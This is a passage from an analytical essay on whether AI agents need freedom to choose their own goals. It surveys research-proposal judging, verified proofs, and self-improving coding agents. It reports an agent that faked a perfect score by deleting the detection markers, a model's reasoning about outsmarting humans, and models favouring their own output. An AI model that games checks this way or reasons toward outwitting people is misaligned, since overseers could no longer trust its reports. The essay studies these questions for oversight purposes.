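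Part of the disagreement came from haste. Each researcher had about six minutes alone with each proposal and four more to discuss it. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would probably help with both. It would help less with the 23% in which researchers expected different results, for example because they disagreed about how well a technique would work in new settings. In another 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. These last two groups, together 44% of the disagreements, correspond to the problems of foreseeing a result and judging its worth.

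The experts were comparing proposals for quality, which may be harder than spotting danger. A reviewer can easily reject an obviously dangerous goal, such as putting solvent beside a heater. But a reviewer who can't tell which of two projects is better will also struggle to judge whether a project is worth its risk.

### How well models judge

If people can't review every goal an agent invents, designers might ask a language model to do it. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. The other 18 scored too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

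Even 60% is weak evidence of skill. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. If all 19 models had guessed at random, independently of each other, the best score would still have reached about 60% roughly two times in five. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and improved by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which would be surprising if it were only guessing.

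Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although both were among the leaders on general tests of agents, so their general ability evidently hadn't made them better at this task.

Fable 5 did much worse when both proposals answered the same question. It chose correctly in 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right. In same-question pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more closely, although the task was to judge whether the research was worth doing and their instructions told them not to focus on how well it answered the question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on these pairs.

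Swapping the order of the two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. A designer who used such a model to approve goals should at least ask it twice, with the options reversed the second time.

Models may be poor judges of their own work as well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people.

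The tasks in this series include graphic design and planning research projects, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on an earlier round. In October the leading models averaged 65%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher.

Bias toward its own output is a serious fault in a model that reviews goals, because the same model often proposes them, as in LMA3. Even a separate copy, like the one that judged Voyager's attempts, would presumably have the same bias. Using a different model might reduce the bias, and having people rate a sample of the same goals would show whether it did.

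### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers a much better check on whether an agent has achieved its goal. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Someone reading a line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Lean's community certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

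People still have to check that the theorem Lean verified is the one mathematicians meant. OMNI's potato task shows why, since its English description mentioned a knife that its code never required the agent to pick up. But the statement of a theorem is far shorter than a proof of 17 million lines, and many people can read it. An overseer can therefore be sure that the proof is correct without following it or having foreseen how it would go.

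Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show how much it is worth. Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had signed a declaration about AI companies' efforts to solve famous problems, which Tao published on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The signatories accept that language models can now solve major open problems. According to a Chinese news report, *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (第一财经, 2026), they argue that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim of understanding.

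The declaration argues partly from history. A famous problem used to be a good target because solving it usually required a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the solution until students could learn it, which sometimes took decades. If companies measure success by the number of problems solved, they can raise that number without producing much that anyone understands. The declaration warns that producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

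In the Korean news report *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* (정, 2026), Sang-il Oum, a mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, describes a small-scale version of this. He says more and more papers come from people outside mathematics who have used a language model to find a counterexample to some minor problem. He says some of these people claim a solution without understanding it, and their papers are often hard to read.

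Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to work out what AI proofs mean, as they have with long human proofs.

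The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives Nguyen some support. A shorter version, of 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the original. Reading it at a line a second would take about 21 hours. That wouldn't be enough to understand it, but people have a better chance of studying a proof of that length. The medallists could reply that somebody still has to study it, and that a company that has already announced the result has little reason to pay for that work.

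Both sides accept that a checked proof is correct, so better checking can't resolve their disagreement. Similarly, even a perfect test of success shows only whether an agent achieved its goal, not whether anyone should have wanted that goal. When LMA3 adopted "waste food" as a goal, a more accurate judge would only have confirmed more reliably that it had wasted food.

Overseers can check whether an agent achieved a goal only after it has tried, but they need to decide whether the goal is acceptable before it starts. A designer who writes a list of goals decides once for each goal and can take as long as needed. If the agent invents its own goals, someone has to decide on each new one, and the results from *TASTE* suggest that experts working quickly would often disagree.

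Mathematicians had been convinced for generations that the Riemann hypothesis was important, so Alpöge and Claude didn't have to decide whether it was worth proving. A conjecture that an agent invents has no such history. Hughes and colleagues warn that an open-ended system free to explore all of mathematics might end up proving obscure theorems. Lean could check the proof of every one of them without showing whether any were important.

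## Evidence on whether capable agents need an unlimited goal space

Few developers will accept a limit on an agent's goals if it stops the agent doing work that people want. Some researchers claim only that agents learn more from varied training tasks. Others claim that agents should set those tasks themselves, or that an agent must be free to choose its own goals while it works. Evidence that varied training helps doesn't show that a working agent needs to choose its own goals.

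### Arguments for more freedom

The best-known argument is in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who study artificial evolution. They argue that hard results depend on earlier discoveries ("stepping stones"), which often look nothing like the final result. Engineers used vacuum tubes for decades, for example, before anyone built a computer with them. A search that keeps only what seems closer to its objective will therefore throw away discoveries it needs. Stanley and Lehman conclude that people with ambitious aims often do better to collect whatever is new and interesting.

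This argument is about what a search should keep, and a search can keep stepping stones within a bounded goal space. If the five-object robot can reach a difficult arrangement only through an unpromising one, its designer can allow both. The argument is a stronger objection to a short list of goals chosen because they seem to lead towards the final result, because it assumes that designers can't tell which goals lead there.

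Ecoffet and colleagues make a similar point about science, noting that for many years AI researchers couldn't tell how important deep neural networks would become. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share. The controlled society would probably make much slower progress, but the free one might publish discoveries that it should have kept secret, such as better weapons. They offer this as a metaphor and don't claim to know the best balance between freedom and control.

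Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman AI must be open-ended because, by definition, it can do a wide range of tasks better than any person, and people gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. They doubt that a model will learn this kind of invention from a fixed collection of human data, because inventors continually adapt to what they have already found and seldom record that process in full. They accept that a suitable dataset could exist but think nobody is likely to assemble it efficiently in advance.

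One of their own examples, AlphaGo, shows that this conclusion doesn't require an agent to invent goals. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had only the goal of winning at Go, yet they count it as open-ended. It played moves that professionals would rarely have chosen, and it kept finding strategies that beat people even as they improved by studying its games.

Hughes and colleagues add that AlphaGo was superhuman only within the rules of one game, and that such self-play can't by itself produce science that combines ideas from separate fields. This is a good reason to think a general system needs a wide range of goals, but it doesn't show whether people or the system should supply them.

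In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argues that businesses will prefer an AI that acts to one that only gives advice, because it doesn't have to wait for a person at every step. He also argues that it should become more intelligent, since it can learn which data to gather, which experiments to run and how to spend its computing time. But these are choices about how to pursue a goal, and an agent could make all of them even if its goal came from a fixed list.

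### The cost of waiting for instructions

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed on Arbital, among other things, how much human attention a safe system would need. Christiano thought that a system that always waited for real instructions, instead of mostly predicting them, would be little safer and would be "obviously operating at an incredible disadvantage".

His reason was that people would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. They might also need advice from other AI systems to make those decisions, and those systems would need instructions too. If each decision required ten others, and this continued for three levels, there would be 1,111 decisions in total, including the one at the top.

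Yudkowsky replied that a system that takes orders need not be at a computational disadvantage to one that works out for itself what is best in the long term. He thought the self-directed system would more likely than not be much harder to build safely. He also expected that predictions of people's instructions would fail at some of the most important moments.

To show how, he imagined ten barrels that a person can look into but an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. Given what it has heard, the AI reasonably predicts "red" for the tenth barrel, but the person can see that the balls in it are white.

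Yudkowsky also worried that small errors would add up. Suppose there is a 1% chance in each round that a person would raise an important objection. A system that always predicts the most likely response would never predict an objection. Over 100 independent rounds, however, there is a 63% chance that the person would have objected at least once.

In this exchange, neither of them was defending an agent that picks its own ends, since Christiano's system tries to do what its user would have asked. His point about the time people spend also applies only to some limits on goals. The five-object robot can choose among its 768 permitted arrangements without consulting anyone, so people spend time once to write the list instead of giving orders at every decision.

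### Mazes, obstacle courses and billions of tasks

Lehman and Stanley tested the idea of stepping stones in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved controllers for a simulated robot in mazes, using two methods. The first favoured controllers that finished close to the exit, which led robots into dead ends near it. The second, novelty search, favoured controllers that finished somewhere new, regardless of where the exit was. In the harder maze, novelty search produced a controller that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs, while the first method did so in only 3.

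Novelty search had no target, but its search was limited. The researchers defined "new" as a new finishing position, which takes two coordinates to describe, and the walls restricted where the robot could go. When they opened the outer wall, novelty search lost most of its advantage because the robot could keep reaching new places by wandering away from the maze. The experiment is good evidence for exploring a goal space widely, but it also suggests that a well-chosen boundary can make exploration more useful.

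POET, a system from 2019, also varied the tasks. It trained a population of simulated agents, each paired with its own obstacle course, while gradually changing the courses and occasionally moving agents between them. Hughes and colleagues report that agents eventually mastered courses they couldn't have learned to cross through direct training. But POET's designers had fixed which features of a course could change, so Hughes and colleagues expect the system to stop producing anything new once its agents can cross every possible terrain.

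AdA trained on a bounded set of 25 billion task variants, with a preference for those from which it could learn most, and became able to handle a widening range of tasks that it had never practised. Its improvement levelled off after about a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to both the limited variety of tasks and the size of its neural network. Enlarging either one helped it generalise more widely. Because the size of the network also limited AdA, the plateau doesn't show how much it would have gained by inventing its own tasks.

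### Models that set their own training tasks

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on programming puzzles that the models wrote themselves. Each puzzle involves a Python program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to work out one of these from the other two or, if the program is missing, from several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter then runs the program to check the answer.

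The model also earns a reward for setting puzzles of the right difficulty. A puzzle that it always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − s, where s is the share of its attempts that succeed, so a puzzle that it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one that it solves seven times earns 0.125. This encourages the model to practise on puzzles that are hard for it but solvable.

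Zhao and colleagues compared the results with those of models that other researchers had trained on problems chosen by people. Each score below is an average across coding and mathematics benchmarks. The last column shows the score of the best comparison model trained from the same base model.

| Starting model | Before training | After self-set puzzles | After human-chosen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
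| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Training on self-set puzzles beat training on human-chosen problems only when the model already specialised in code. It did worse when training started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B or from Llama. Zhao and colleagues emphasise the score of 50.4, which beat the best earlier model of that size by 1.8 points, but that earlier model started from the general version of Qwen2.5-7B rather than a coding model. The benefit of self-set puzzles grew with the size of the Qwen coding models, from 5.7 points for the smallest to 13.2 for the largest, so larger models might gain more from setting their own tasks.

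Teaching the model to propose better puzzles added 1.4 points over just asking for them. Removing two of the three kinds of puzzle the researchers had designed cut the score by 3.5 points. In this experiment, the variety people had built in mattered more than the model's skill at choosing tasks. The model could write any suitable program, but it couldn't invent another kind of puzzle or mark its own answers. The researchers also barred programs that used certain sensitive software packages.

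The Llama model sometimes produced worrying reasoning, and in one example wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that this kind of training still needs human oversight. They don't report a comparable check of a Llama model trained on human-chosen problems, so it is unclear whether letting the model set its own puzzles caused this reasoning.

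### Agents that rewrite their own code

A different line of research lets agents change how they work while people keep control of the test. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that edit their own tools and procedures. The system starts with one agent and keeps an archive of descendants that can still edit code. In each round, it selects a parent from the archive. A language model reads the record of the parent's attempts and suggests an improvement, which the parent makes by rewriting its own code. The system then tests the new agent on a fixed set of programming problems.

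The system gives weaker agents a chance to become stepping stones. If an agent solves a share a of the problems and has n working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent that solves half the problems and has nine children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves a fifth of the problems and has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose the second agent as the first.

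The agents initially solved 20% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test based on real faults in open-source software. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system for 80 rounds and compared it with versions that lacked one of its features.

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% |
| Always selects the best agent so far | 39.7% |
| The original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% |
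| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% |

These results support Stanley and Lehman's argument, because always building on the best agent did worse than also building on weaker ones. Two of the winning agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. The improvement also carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rose from 19.0% to 59.5% on SWE-bench when it used the winning agent's code. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the gain was only about one percentage point with either of two other models, so some improvements seem to depend on the model.

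The full system cost about $22,000 to run, or roughly $730 for each percentage point gained. The version in which the original agent made all the changes cost about $10,000, or roughly $530 per point. But the cheaper version's progress slowed quickly, so spending more on it might not have matched the full system's gains.

The agents could invent improvements to themselves but could not change the benchmark that defined success, the rules of the archive or the underlying language model. Zhang and colleagues list the narrow scope of the task among their safeguards, and suggest that later systems could let the tasks change as well.

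A fixed test didn't prevent cheating. In another experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools when they hadn't. They used special markers in the agents' records to detect false claims. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible.

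In the earlier system, people wrote the procedure by which agents decided what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor system, in which agents can edit that procedure too. In one task, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. Over 100 rounds, the median test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. It reached only 0.213 when the improvement procedure couldn't change and 0.116 without an archive.

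The new agents practised by writing rewards for making a robot walk forward. The researchers then asked them to write rewards for getting its body as high as possible. The agents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while a version of the earlier system that people had adapted to the task often got it only to stand tall. But the adapted system's median score was 0.348, and the difference between its scores and the new agents' wasn't statistically significant.

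This experiment shows that agents can write useful goals for another system to pursue, but people supplied the purpose of those goals. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks, the evaluation and the language models stayed fixed, and that they haven't shown unlimited improvement.

Agents can also rewrite themselves after deployment. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem. Its designers don't fix its methods in advance, but the agent still works on a problem somebody else set.

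### Results on goals that people posed

People chose the goals behind some of the most impressive recent results. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to write programs and a fixed evaluator to score them. One of its problems was to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, used a similar approach to find a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method people had used since 1969.

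Both systems keep a varied collection of programs and build on others besides the current best, so they can benefit from stepping stones without changing the goal or the test.

The proofs of November 2026 are stronger evidence. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which a person had posed long before. Three days after that proof appeared, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, which dates from the late 1970s, is whether computing certain quantities, such as the permanent of a matrix, takes an unmanageable number of additions and multiplications. These results show that an AI can make major discoveries without choosing which question to answer.

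The proofs don't show that an AI could succeed without choosing its own subgoals. A long proof depends on many intermediate results that nobody has listed in advance, so an agent restricted to an approved list would probably fail. The proofs also don't show how the models became so capable. Setting their own tasks during training might have helped, even though people posed the final question.

Assigned goals may also work unusually well in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers more ordinary work. In October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

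By OpenAI's figures, agents' success on assigned research tasks doubled in seven months. The figures don't include agents that chose their own tasks, so they can't show whether such agents would have contributed more. But they do suggest that developers still have a lot to gain from making agents better at the work people give them.

### Choosing research questions

A limit on goals would probably hinder an agent most when it is deciding what to investigate. Designers can't list the questions that future discoveries will raise the way they can list the arrangements of five objects. A list of research topics from 1900 would have left out most of modern computer science. Zhao and colleagues add that if AI becomes much more capable than people, it may have little left to learn from human-designed tasks.

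How much a limited goal space holds agents back today depends on how well they choose goals. The evidence so far suggests they choose poorly. In the experiment by Baig and colleagues, most models did no better than guessing when they compared research proposals, and Epoch AI found that models tended to reuse existing ideas. An agent that chooses questions badly loses little if people choose for it, but the limit will hold agents back more if they get better at choosing.

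Designers could let an agent propose questions freely but start work only on those a person approves. If each approval takes half an hour, one reviewer can keep 16 agents busy on projects that each take an eight-hour day. If each project takes ten minutes, reviewing it takes three times as long as doing it. Approval is therefore much more practical for major research questions than for the small decisions that worried Christiano.

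Ecoffet and colleagues warn that open-ended search with human guidance can require too many resources to run. They also cite a 2014 study by Brian Woolley and Stanley in which human guidance made novelty search more efficient. Guidance can save more resources than it uses if people steer an agent away from unproductive questions. But some strange questions lead to important discoveries, and a hurried reviewer may reject those too.

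### How much freedom the evidence supports

The case for varied training tasks is strong. AdA generalised better with more tasks, and the models in *Absolute Zero* did better with more kinds of puzzle. Designers can supply this variety without letting agents invent goals, as they did for AdA. Varied training might also make agents less safe by encouraging reward-seeking, but that is a separate question from whether it improves capability.

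There is moderate evidence that agents benefit from setting their own training tasks. The models in *Absolute Zero* improved substantially without anyone writing problems for them, which will matter more as good human-written problems run out. But human-chosen problems worked better for two of the three starting models. The self-set puzzles also had a fixed format and an automatic check, so the results support letting a model fill in the details of its tasks more than letting it choose what kinds of goals to pursue.

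None of these studies shows that agents must choose their own ends once they are at work. Testing this would require giving two copies of the same agent equal budgets and tools. One copy would choose its projects from a list written by experts, while the other could choose any project. Judges would then rate the results without knowing which copy had produced them. If the free copy did better only because it had more projects to choose from, a longer list might close the gap.

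General assistants need a goal space that nobody has listed, because their users can ask for almost anything. An assistant restricted to 768 approved requests would lose most of its value. But the user chooses among the possible goals, so a general agent can need a practically unlimited goal space without needing the freedom to set its own goals.

### What developers would lose

Limiting an agent's goals may make it less capable, and the developer may lose customers to a rival whose agent has no such limit. Suppose a company's warehouse robots handle 100 orders an hour, but 95 if they choose only from a list of tested goals. The limit reduces capability by 5%, but the company could lose all its customers if they always pick the fastest service. If every company adopts the same limit, each handles 5% fewer orders an hour, but none gains an advantage over the others.

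Gwern's prediction that businesses will prefer agents to advisers depends heavily on this kind of competition. Part of Christiano's objection to waiting for instructions does too, because a "disadvantage" is relative to somebody else. A rule that applied to all developers would remove that part of his objection. It wouldn't reduce the human time needed to give the instructions, and it would work only if developers couldn't avoid it by moving elsewhere or hiding what their agents do.

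The pressure to remove limits also depends on the kind of limit. Developers who sell assistants have a strong reason to let users ask for anything, but less reason to let the assistant choose its own goals, because customers are paying for help with theirs. A company that wants to automate its own research would have more reason to let its agents choose their goals if they became better than its staff at deciding what to study. Waiting for human approval of each question would then slow the research, and the company would have to weigh that delay against the risk of being overtaken.
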